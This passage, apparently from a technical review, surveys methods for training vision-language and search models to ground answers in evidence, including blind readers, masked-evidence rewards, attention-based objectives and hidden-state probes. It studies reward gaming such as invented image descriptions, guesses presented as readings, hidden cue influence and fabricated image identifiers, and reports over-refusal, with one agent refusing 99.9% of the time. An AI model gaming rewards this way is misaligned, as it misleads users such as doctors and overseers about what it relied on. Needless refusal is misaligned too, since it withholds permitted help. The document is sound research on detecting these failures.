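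*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a second model as the judge. The judge reads the question and the answering model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what that model would answer if a cue, such as a professor's opinion, were missing. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction matches what the model actually answers without the cue. Otherwise, the answering model rewrites the reasoning until the judge predicts correctly, and training favours the rewritten version. This discourages the model from hiding a cue's influence or claiming an influence the cue didn't have.

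On one set of inference problems, the judge detected 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer before it was trained, and 87% afterward, with false alarms below 3%. The training helped much less with cues that argued against an answer, and it did not transfer between removing cues and asking different but related questions. A model trained to report the influence of professors' opinions might therefore still give a poor account of how it used a letter.

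### A second model that can't see the image

Another approach is to make the answering model write down its evidence and test whether the written evidence is enough. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, do this with images:

1. The answering model sees an image and a question, and describes whatever in the image is relevant without giving the answer.
2. A *blind reader*, a language model without access to the image, answers the question using the description.
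3. The blind reader also flags descriptions that simply state the answer.
4. The answering model gets a reward if the blind reader is right and has not flagged the description. A small penalty discourages repetition.

The formula for the reward is

reward = solved × honest × repetition penalty

The first two factors are each 0 or 1, and the third is at most 1. So a description that lets the blind reader answer correctly still earns nothing if the reader flags it.

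The description matters only if the reader cannot see the image. *Seeing with You* (2026) reports that when a model received both the image and a caption early in training, it tended to use the image and ignore the caption. The researchers therefore withheld the image at first.

Liu and colleagues used 5,000 questions to train Qwen2-VL-2B in this way, then gave it ordinary training on complete answers. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 0.5 to 3.8 points higher than with ordinary training alone, depending on the data used for the ordinary training. The first stage included questions from two of the benchmarks, ChartQA and TextVQA, so some of the gains on those two may reflect practice on similar questions.

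The descriptions improved slightly and became shorter. On POPE, a test of whether models invent objects, the blind reader's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.3%, and the average description shrank from 464 to 365 tokens.

Liu and colleagues damaged the images at test time to check whether the model had come to depend more on them. They report the share of the original accuracy that remained, and the accuracies below are calculated from that share. ChartQA contains questions about charts, and GQA contains questions about everyday photos.

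| Benchmark | Image | Ordinary training | With the blind reader stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Intact | 51.9% | 59.0% |
| ChartQA | Partial noise | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| ChartQA | Pure noise | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| GQA | Intact | 52.1% | 53.1% |
| GQA | Partial noise | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| GQA | Pure noise | 27.4% | 28.0% |

On ChartQA, most of the seven-point gain disappeared when the images were noisy, which suggests that the model was reading more from intact charts. But priors were of little use on ChartQA anyway. On GQA, both models were right more than a quarter of the time when given nothing but noise, and the new stage did not reduce successful guessing.

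### When an invented description is enough

The reward never compares the description with the image. In the missing X-ray example, a model could guess pneumonia from the doctor's text and describe "a dense white area in the lower right lung". The blind reader would then answer "pneumonia", and the model would get the full reward even though it never received the X-ray.

Flagging leaked answers does not prevent this. Liu and colleagues instruct the blind reader not to flag a description for stating a visual fact that happens to be the answer. An exception like this is necessary because an honest answer to "What colour is the train?" has to mention the colour. But the blind reader can't tell whether "the train is brown" is an observation or a guess.

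If a model guesses correctly with probability *g*, it can invent descriptions to fit its guesses and be rewarded about as often. If describing the image accurately is rewarded with probability *a*, the incentive to look is *a* − *g*, the same as when a judge checks only the final answer. Writing a description may still encourage the model to look at the image. Liu and colleagues reduce *g* by favouring questions whose answers are hard to infer from the wording.

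The paper acknowledges that a description can be sufficient without being true. It requires the description to contain enough information and to depend on the image, but the reward tests only the first requirement. A developer could test the second by replacing the image with one that has a different answer and checking whether the description changes to match.

The same gap appears in related methods. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the answering model reread its own description without the image, and counts the description as faithful if the model reaches the right answer. Since the writer and the reader are the same model, they share priors, so the reader may fill in details missing from the description with the writer's guesses.

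*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a separate blind reader's judgments with people's on 979 descriptions, and the two agreed in 86.3% of cases. But the people judged only whether a description was enough to reach the correct answer, not whether it matched the image. The agreement shows that the blind reader is fairly good at judging sufficiency, but it doesn't show how many of the descriptions were accurate.

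Wang and colleagues also use the blind reader to decide which part of a wrong answer to penalise. They reduce the penalty on the description if it was sufficient, because the error probably came from the reasoning, and increase it otherwise. This addresses the problem of useful evidence going uncredited when later reasoning fails. Removing the reward for descriptions lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 79.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in images, but made almost no difference on MMMU, where blind models already do well.

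The gap is easier to narrow with documents, because a model can quote its evidence exactly. A developer could require the model to copy the relevant lines of the letter, use a program to reject any line that doesn't appear there, and have a blind reader answer from the quotations. A model could still guess 5 mg and then find a matching line to quote, but the doctor would at least know that the line is in the letter.

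### Cost and requirements

The methods differ less in computing cost than in what the developer has to supply.

| Method | Extra work during training | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note for the reward model | At least one run on an altered prompt | Altered prompts, plus correct answers for rule C | Influence that doesn't change the answer |
| Labels from repeated runs | Four runs for each source | Sources that the developer can remove, and the answer each points to | Sources that the model used but didn't need |
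| Predicting the other answer | A run on an altered prompt and a prediction by a second model | Altered prompts | Kinds of influence absent from training |
| A blind reader | One answer from a second model | Correct answers | Invented descriptions that lead to the right answer |

Ferreira and colleagues' notes add little computation, since neither the reward model nor the answering model needs extra training to produce them. Hase and Potts put the cost of a small version of their experiment at about $6.25. Li and colleagues report that rereading the descriptions lengthened a training run for a 7-billion-parameter model from about 10.5 to 13 hours.

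Making the altered prompts can be harder than running them. In Math Book, the researchers had planted the clue themselves, so they knew exactly what to remove. In a real letter, someone has to find the relevant fact everywhere it appears and replace it without making the letter inconsistent. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having one language model find the passages and another rewrite them, but they did not test this. A blind reader avoids the problem because it needs only the original evidence and a known answer.

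Repeated runs also take a lot of compute when an answer has many possible sources. Zhou and colleagues use four runs per source, so an answer drawing on ten search results would need 40 runs. Their trained models don't need these repeated runs in use, because they identify their sources in a single pass. But across several kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong about one time in six, and Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model without each source when the stakes are high.

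## Rewards that stop paying for correct guesses

Better information helps a judge recognise guesses, but developers also want the answering model to guess less. Most developers who train models on images still reward only the final answer, and accuracy can then rise while the model uses the images less.

### What a reward for correct answers teaches

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) measured this in medicine in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version that another team had rewarded for correct answers to PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. Both models answered 400 questions from four medical benchmarks with the right image, with a gray image, and with another image from the same benchmark.

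| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four benchmarks | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Answers that changed with another image | 48.2% | 39.8% |
| PMC-VQA accuracy, right image | 50% | 57% |
| PMC-VQA accuracy, gray image | 29% | 48% |
| PMC-VQA accuracy, another image | 25% | 44% |

Overall, the model answered only nine more of the 400 questions correctly, which could easily be chance. The number of questions on which its answer changed with the image fell by about 34, which is harder to attribute to chance. The most informative change was on PMC-VQA, where accuracy rose by 7 points with the right image and 19 points with a gray one. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy with a gray image stayed the same or fell. The model had probably learned clues in the wording of the questions it trained on.

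Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that 60% of the trained model's answers ignored the image entirely. The same answer can be right for two images, such as two scans that both show a normal liver.

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a test of a third model, trained only on medical text. The researchers asked whether the liver was normal and supplied a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The model's output included a warning that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for assessing the liver, but still described a normal liver. The model trained with images did not give an answer, so its training had not removed every check on the image.

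In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving geometry problems, training it with either the real figures or gray rectangles in their place. In tests with the real figures, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 41.3% after training with real figures, and to 30.0% after training with gray rectangles. About half of the gain therefore needed no visual information in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%.

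The model trained on gray images gained at most about three points when the figures were also missing from the test, so better guessing doesn't explain this result. It had learned something that helps only when a figure is present, perhaps better habits of calculation. Accuracy can rise because a model reasons better, even if it doesn't get better at reading figures or guessing.

Longer training made the model worse at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate. Accuracy on a separate test of this skill fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3% after two 400-step runs with real figures, while accuracy on the geometry problems reached 43.6% and 45.3%. The larger model improved by 3.5 points on the same test after training with real figures, so the loss is not inevitable.

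### The same reward with different questions

Ye and colleagues then kept the reward and changed the questions. They drew plots with 8 or 12 labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with a copy that differed in one way. In one pair, the lowest point moves from x = −1 to x = 6 while the question stays the same. Without the plots, the untrained model answered correctly 0.3% of the time.

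After 100 steps of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, denser plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training for 30 steps raised accuracy by about 32 points with real plots and by almost nothing with gray images. In another version, the researchers kept the plots but added captions that contained the answers. The model earned as much reward in training as before, but its accuracy rose only 12 points when it had to read the plots without captions.

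Training on plots alone lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this drop and kept more than 80% of the gain on plots, although Ye and colleagues ran each mixture only once.

Making guesses almost always fail therefore works well, but it's easy only when a program can generate the questions. Real X-rays and letters mostly show what a doctor would expect, so many guesses about them will be right. A developer who trains on such material has to change the reward instead.

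### Why penalties for wrong answers are not enough

Rewarding only correctness favours guessing over abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong, even when abstaining would have been better.

Suppose a developer subtracts λ for a wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention. A guess that is right with probability *g* then earns g − λ(1 − g) on average, so guessing pays when

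g > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure, so good guesses are still rewarded. If the doctor's description makes pneumonia 85% likely, guessing pneumonia earns 0.70 on average. Setting λ to 9 raises the threshold to 90%, but then a model that reads X-rays with 85% accuracy would also abstain. The penalty depends only on how often the answer is right, so it doesn't distinguish a good guess from an equally reliable reading.

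### DeFacto: training with the evidence masked

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, added training cases in which even a correct answer loses reward. They built a dataset of about 100,000 images from existing benchmarks, including photographs, charts and scanned documents. Software finds the evidence for each question in three steps:

1. A language model lists what to look for. For "What does his shirt say?", the list is "a man" and "man's shirt".
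2. Other programs propose regions that contain objects or text, and a detector scores how well each one fits the list.
3. Regions that score above a threshold count as evidence, and the others count as irrelevant.

The model trains on the original image, a version with the evidence masked, and a version with irrelevant regions masked. The last version is there to stop the model from treating every mask as a signal to abstain. For each image, the model writes the coordinates of the regions it relies on, its reasoning, and an answer. The reward has three parts:

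reward = answer reward + λ₁ × format reward + λ₂ × region reward

The format reward is a fixed amount for following the required layout. The answer reward depends on whether the evidence is visible:

| Answer | Evidence visible | Evidence masked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | −(guess penalty + correct-guess penalty) |
| Wrong | 0 | −guess penalty |
| "Unknown" | −abstention penalty | +abstention reward |

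When the evidence is masked, the reward therefore penalizes a correct answer more than a wrong one. A correct answer is also the clearer sign that the model has a prior strong enough to replace the evidence.

The region reward applies only when the evidence is visible. It rises with the average overlap between the model's regions and the evidence, falls with the overlap between the model's regions and irrelevant regions, and is negative if the model outputs no region. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

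### What each strategy earns

An example with invented numbers shows how the answer reward changes the incentives. Suppose a third of the training images have their evidence masked, and the model guesses correctly half the time. The penalty for a correct guess is 1, and all other penalties and the reward for abstaining are 0.5.

| Strategy | Evidence visible | Evidence masked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
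| Always guess | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Always answer "Unknown" | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| Guess, but abstain if the evidence looks masked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Read with 90% accuracy, and abstain if the evidence is masked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

Always guessing now earns nothing on average, and reading earns the most. The correct-guess penalty also reduces the benefit of guessing better. With these weights, always guessing earns g/3 − 0.17, compared with 2g/3 − 0.17 without the penalty.

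A correct guess still earns the full reward whenever the evidence is visible, so a model can do fairly well with the third strategy, which checks only whether evidence is missing. If the model's guesses are right 85% of the time, this strategy earns 0.73, almost as much as reading the evidence. The region reward makes the strategy harder because the model must also point to the evidence, but a model can point to the right region and still answer from its prior.

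The correct-guess penalty can also backfire early in training, because GRPO compares only answers to the same input. Suppose the model gives four answers to an image with masked evidence, two correct and two wrong, and never says "Unknown". The correct guesses each receive a reward of −1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. This gives the correct guesses an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1, so training makes the wrong answers more likely. The model has to abstain at least occasionally before the reward can favour abstention. Xu and colleagues' full recipe includes supervised training with "Unknown" as the target, which should help.

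If the masking software misses a second copy of the evidence, a model that finds and reads that copy gets the harshest penalty. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors make occasional errors.

### What DeFacto achieved

The table compares versions of the recipe, all starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column is a score from 0 to 100 on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. The score requires both a correct answer and regions that match the marked ones. The other columns show accuracy in percent.

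| Training | VQAv2 | OKVQA | ScienceQA | VSR | DocVQA | TextVQA | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 58.9 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 79.1 | 0.7 |
| Supervised, original images | 61.2 | 42.0 | 82.7 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 56.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, with masked images | 66.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 2.9 |
| The same plus GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format | 70.4 | 56.9 | 85.9 | 58.4 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 20.9 |
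| Full recipe | 72.1 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 82.9 | 35.5 |

Supervised training on the original images made the model much worse at reading documents, so part of the later improvement only made up for that loss. The full recipe scored between 0.6 and 7.4 points higher than the untrained model. The last step added the rewards and penalties for masked images at the same time as the region reward, so the table cannot show which of them helped.

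On the 1,500 questions, 5.6% of DeFacto's answers were correct but pointed to the wrong region, compared with 11.0% for DeepEyes and 11.6% for GRIT, two earlier models that reason with parts of an image. These percentages don't cover every answer. Xu and colleagues classify 22.8% of DeFacto's answers as wrong, but its accuracy of 60.8% on the same benchmark implies that 39.2% were wrong.

When the researchers masked the parts of the images marked as evidence, DeFacto abstained 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes and 46.1% for GRIT. They take this to confirm that DeFacto's correct answers depend on the evidence. But DeFacto had been trained to abstain on masked images, and it still answered more than a third of the questions.

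### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to the ordinary training loss, which rewards predicting the reference answer. For an image V, question Q and answer A, the best model that ignores the image has a loss only I(A; V | Q) above the lowest possible. This term is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known, and it is close to zero when the question alone is enough to predict the answer. Ordinary training data also contain no examples of what to do when the image is missing or wrong.

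Their remedy trains the model on example replies instead of rewards. The model sees each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image of a different kind. For the last three, the target reply is a refusal to answer. An earlier stage trains the model to match questions with the right images, but it seems to add little.

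Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of mirages among replies to blank or wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The next table shows how the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on the training examples. The middle columns give the mirage rate for each kind of input.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Right images refused |
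|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Fine-tuning only on the right images led to mirages in almost every case. A model also trained on blank images declined every blank image but accepted nearly all the wrong ones, so it had learned to recognise blank images but not to check whether an image fits the question. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't solve the problem either.

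Even with all four kinds, the model could learn to check what kind of image it has and then guess. Most of the remaining mirages occur on wrong images of the same kind, which that check can't detect. As with judges, the remedy is to add cases in which the evidence is present but altered, as in Ye and colleagues' paired plots.

### GRACE: the same approach for documents

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether retrieved passages contain the answer. In half of the training cases, they replaced the passages that contained the evidence. They took the replacements from several search systems so that many would be relevant enough to look useful.

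The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is missing. In the second case, it may add an answer from its own knowledge, with a warning. The reward builds up in stages:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong decision about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly says the evidence is missing | 1.5 |
| Correctly says the evidence is present | 1.5 + content reward |

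The content reward measures how closely the quotation and the answer match the reference texts. When the evidence is missing, a correct guess with an invented quotation earns only 0.5, the same as a wrong guess.

The scale favours answering. Suppose the model thinks the evidence is present with probability *p* and expects a content reward of *c*. Claiming evidence earns 0.5 + p(1 + c) on average, and saying that it is missing earns 0.5 + (1 − p). Claiming evidence is therefore better when

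p > 1 / (2 + c)

If c = 1, the model should claim evidence even when it thinks there is only a 34% chance that the passages contain any.

The table below shows results for Qwen3-4B. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers. For questions with evidence, the table gives the share the model answered correctly, and for questions without evidence, the share where it said the evidence was missing or declined to answer. A language model judged the responses to both.

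| Training | QASPER, with evidence | QASPER, without | HotpotQA, with evidence | HotpotQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| TrustAlign | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

TrustAlign, which trains on preferences for well-supported responses, refused nearly every question on HotpotQA. ARENA's reward doesn't account for missing evidence, and its model usually answered anyway. GRACE best balanced answering and refusing, but it still failed to recognise missing evidence in a quarter to a third of cases. It was also less successful with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where it corrected the model's excessive refusals but lowered correct refusals from 89.2% to 44.6%. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

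GRACE checks whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the model used it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) adds a similar check for search agents by rewarding reasoning that is faithful to the retrieved text. Comparing quotations with a reference also has an advantage over relying only on a model judge. In *VIG-RL* (2026), a model was trained to insert retrieved images into its answers using only a model judge's scores. It got 80.5 for its text and 0.0 for its choice of images, because it wrote fluently but made up the image identifiers.

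### Comparing outputs inside the training objective

Other methods leave the reward unchanged and add a term to the training objective that favours answers that depend on the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, call theirs PAPO. For each response, they calculate how probable it is with the real image and with 60% of the image masked at random:

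r = P(response | image) / P(response | masked image)

added term = γ × (r − ln r − 1)

The term is zero when masking makes no difference. The part in brackets is 0.09 if masking lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and 0.90 if masking lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3. The weight γ is about 0.01 to 0.02. PAPO needs no labels showing where the evidence is.

PAPO improved average accuracy by 4.4% to 17.5% in relative terms, but the 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with a model whose training had collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% when trained with PAPO and 58.8% with GRPO, with larger gains on tasks that depend more on the image.

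The added term has no upper limit, so a model can increase it without reading any better. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with too large a γ began to write unrelated text, and accuracy fell to 34.4% in one case. Completely black images made this collapse more likely. Adding another term that limits the randomness of the model's word choices usually prevented the collapse, but not when γ was 0.04.

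In *CFPO*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the comparison inside the model. In the attention layers, where the model combines information from the words and the image, they find the parts of the image that get unusually high attention and replace their content with an average over the whole image. They reward a difference between the normal and altered predictions, as PAPO does. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, and 0.7 to 1.25 points higher than with PAPO.

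These gains are in accuracy with the image present, so they don't measure how much guessing fell. Both methods add a bonus for depending on the image, even if the model misreads it, but neither takes reward away from a correct guess.

### Models that refuse too often

Rewarding abstention can produce a model that seldom answers. *To Answer or to Abstain*, a 2026 paper on search agents, reports an extreme case in which agents trained from scratch with a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing ended up refusing 99.9% of the time.

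GRPO's arithmetic probably contributes to this. If one of eight attempts is a refusal and the other seven are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the refusal an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether its reward was 0.05 or 1. An untrained agent often gets every attempt wrong, so even a tiny reward for refusing has a large effect.

DeFacto and GRACE reduce the risk by rewarding abstention only when the evidence is missing. This depends on correct labels and on the model recognising when evidence is missing. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, four runs of the same recipe on one model had refusal rates between 3.5% and 25.0% on the right images. In a run on another model, InternVL3-8B, the rate was 44.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

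A developer can adjust the balance between needless refusals and mirages after training by making the first word of a refusal less probable. In one run, this lowered the refusal rate on right images from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. The better setting depends on the use, since a needless refusal may delay a doctor by a minute and a mirage may lead to the wrong treatment.

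### Guesses that the model labels as guesses

DeFacto's reward also penalises some helpful replies. If the X-ray is missing, a model could reply that there is no image but that the symptoms suggest pneumonia. This reply makes no false claim about the evidence, but DeFacto would treat it as a guess and give it the harshest penalty if the patient does have pneumonia. A model trained this way may withhold general knowledge that the doctor could use.

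GRACE permits labelled guesses but doesn't score them, to avoid encouraging the model to rely on memory. The model then has no incentive to make these guesses accurate. A developer could add a small bonus for a correct guess, given only after the model has correctly said that the evidence is missing. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, and too large a bonus would encourage the model to say that evidence is missing when it isn't.

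*Abstain-R1* (2026) requires its model to decline to guess, then ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. In the doctor's case, the model would ask for the X-ray to be uploaded again.

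## Reading the use of evidence from a model's internal states

Rewarding a model for abstaining helps only when the evidence is missing. When the evidence is present, a correct guess looks like any other correct answer, and detecting the guess from outputs alone takes extra runs on altered evidence. Some researchers instead examine the model's internal states, which might take only one run.

As a model processes its input, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's *hidden states*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a hidden state, such as whether the answer will be correct. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the state *h* by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

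p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The developer fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples with known labels and leaves the model itself unchanged.

### What a probe might see that the text hides

Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between image descriptions that models wrote with and without an image. But two runs can produce the same words from different hidden states, and a probe might detect that difference.

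In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Most of this information was also available without a probe. The model always said "yes" because it always scored "yes" higher than "no", but the gap between the two scores still had an AUROC of 0.89. Probes often add little to the information in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states raised the AUROC for spotting errors by only 0.002 to 0.060 over signals from the output.

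There is some reason to expect more from a probe for evidence use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model doesn't have to represent internally. Whether an answer came from the evidence depends only on what happened inside the model, so the hidden states must contain some trace of it. The right trace is hard to find because a state may contain the dose from the clinic's letter even if the model then answers from its prior. A probe that finds the dose there hasn't shown that the answer depended on it.

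### BICR: learning from black images

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, use black images to train a probe that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. They call the method blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR):

1. A model answers questions about images, and GPT-5 mini marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The model processes each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. Both times, the researchers record the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.
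3. A small neural network turns each state into a confidence between 0 and 1, using the same weights for both.

Training adjusts only the small network, to minimise

loss = correctness loss + β × calibration loss + λ × ranking loss

The correctness loss is low when the network gives right answers high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. The calibration loss is the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both use only the real image. The ranking loss compares the confidence with the real image to the confidence with the black one, and it covers only correct answers:

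ranking loss = average of max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black))

Suppose the required gap γ is 0.2. If the confidence is 0.8 with the real image and 0.7 with the black one, the loss is 0.1. It falls to zero once the confidence with the black image is 0.6 or lower.

The black image is needed only in training. After training, the model processes the prompt once with the real image, and the network outputs its confidence before the model writes anything.

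Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photos from the GQA dataset. They tested it on 30,514 questions, 59% of them from other datasets, including ones about medical images and financial charts. The table compares BICR with seven other methods, with results averaged over five open models. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. If answers with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group's gap is 10 points. AUROC, given here as a percentage, measures how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

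| Method | Based on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Prompts | 38.04% | 55.66% |
| Self-Probing | Prompts | 27.51% | 65.63% |
| Prompt Ensembles | Prompts | 18.46% | 60.00% |
| CCPS | Disturbed hidden states | 15.27% | 63.10% |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 12.22% | 72.94% |
| P(I Know) | Hidden states | 9.31% | 76.57% |
| InternalInspector | Hidden states | 8.30% | 74.85% |
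| BICR | Hidden states | 7.09% | 78.63% |

BICR had the best average on both measures, by 1.2 points of calibration error and 2.1 points of AUROC. It had the highest AUROC for all five models and the lowest calibration error for three.

Removing the ranking loss from BICR lowered AUROC by 3.3 points, to 75.3%, and raised calibration error by one point. The drop in AUROC may overstate what the ranking loss contributes. P(I Know), the same kind of network trained on the correctness loss alone, reached 76.6%. BICR with only the correctness loss should do about as well, but it scored lower, perhaps because its other settings suited the full loss. Full BICR's 2.1-point lead over P(I Know) is therefore probably a better estimate.

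The gains may also depend on the material. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) describes a test on financial charts and documents of BICR and other probes trained only on GQA. It concludes that training a probe improved calibration but not the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

### Confidence is not a measure of use

BICR predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether the model used the evidence to reach it. Suppose the doctor's X-ray does arrive, but the model ignores it and guesses pneumonia from the doctor's text. If the guess is right, the correctness loss trains the probe to give it high confidence. A measure of evidence use should give that guess a low score, and should give a high score to a wrong answer that came from misreading the X-ray.

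The ranking loss doesn't solve this, because it treats every correct answer as if it had needed the image. In this example, the model would have correctly guessed pneumonia with a black film too, but the loss still trains for lower confidence on the black film. Khanmohammadi and colleagues restrict the loss to correct answers, reasoning that a correct answer that relied on the image should get more confidence when the image is present. But the labels don't show which correct answers relied on the image. They acknowledge that the contrast is a proxy, which they use to predict correctness rather than to measure use of the image.

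The BICR paper tests whether the first token of a model's answer changes when each image is replaced with another natural image. The token stayed the same for between 30% of the questions (Gemma-3-27B) and 63% (DeepSeek-VL2). For Qwen3-VL-8B, answers with an unchanged first token were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the rest. BICR gave the unchanged answers an average confidence of 0.69, and the paper argues that a good confidence score should stay high on such answers when they are right. That is sensible for predicting errors, but high confidence then doesn't rule out a guess made without using the image.

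BICR was more useful for guesses that were wrong. The researchers selected wrong answers whose first token was unchanged and had been given a probability above 0.8 by the model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, BICR's average confidence in these answers was 0.49, compared with 0.67 for P(I Know).

The researchers go too far in treating an unchanged first token as a sign that the model answered from its prior. Almost 30% of the test questions ask whether an object is in a photo, and the right answer can be "yes" for both photos, so a model that uses the photos can also begin both answers with the same token.

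### Mirage Probes: labels from two runs

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to recognise answers that didn't depend on the image, whether or not they were correct. They had two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answer each question with and without the image, and labelled the reply with the image by comparing the two:

| Reply without the image | Label for the reply with the image |
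|---|---|
| Gives the same answer in similar words (cosine similarity above 0.7) | Mirage |
| Says that the image is missing or expresses uncertainty because of it | Not a mirage |
| Anything else | Ambiguous, so left out |

A probe trained on these labels could learn to recognise topics or styles of question instead of mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times. When some versions of a question led to a mirage and others didn't, they kept one reply of each kind, so that both replies in a pair concern the same image and almost the same question.

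The table shows accuracy for probes trained on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The first column of results is for a simple classifier that uses only the words of the reply. The second is for a linear probe on the hidden states from the run with the image. The third is for a linear probe on the difference between the hidden states from the two runs.

| Model and benchmark | Words only | States with the image | Difference between runs |
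|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The strong result in the last column is partly circular, because the label depends on what the model wrote without the image and this probe receives states from that same run. Anyone who has both runs can also recover every label without a probe, by applying the labelling rule to the two replies.

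The middle column matters most because it uses only the run with the image. Those probes did better than chance, but on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA the Qwen probe was right less than 60% of the time. Some of the datasets were also tiny, with only 18 examples in the pairs for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

When the researchers used all the labelled replies rather than just the matched pairs, the word classifier did better than the linear probe on Qwen's states, scoring 73–82% against 59–65%, although the two used somewhat different test sets. The word classifier may have been picking up the type of question, which the matched pairs were meant to prevent.

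How far the probes transfer is unknown. Ben-Levi and colleagues report transfer between benchmarks only for the word classifier. Its accuracy fell to 46–57% when it was trained on all the labelled replies from one benchmark and tested on another.

They suggest there are two kinds of mirage: one in which the model internally represents an image that isn't there, and one in which it answers from the text without representing any image. They argue that mixing the two makes probes less accurate, and that this is why the Qwen probe scored 72.0% on VQA-RAD but 61.2% on all three benchmarks together. But the probe's separate scores on the three benchmarks average 62.3%, so the combined score is about what one would expect if mixing had no effect.

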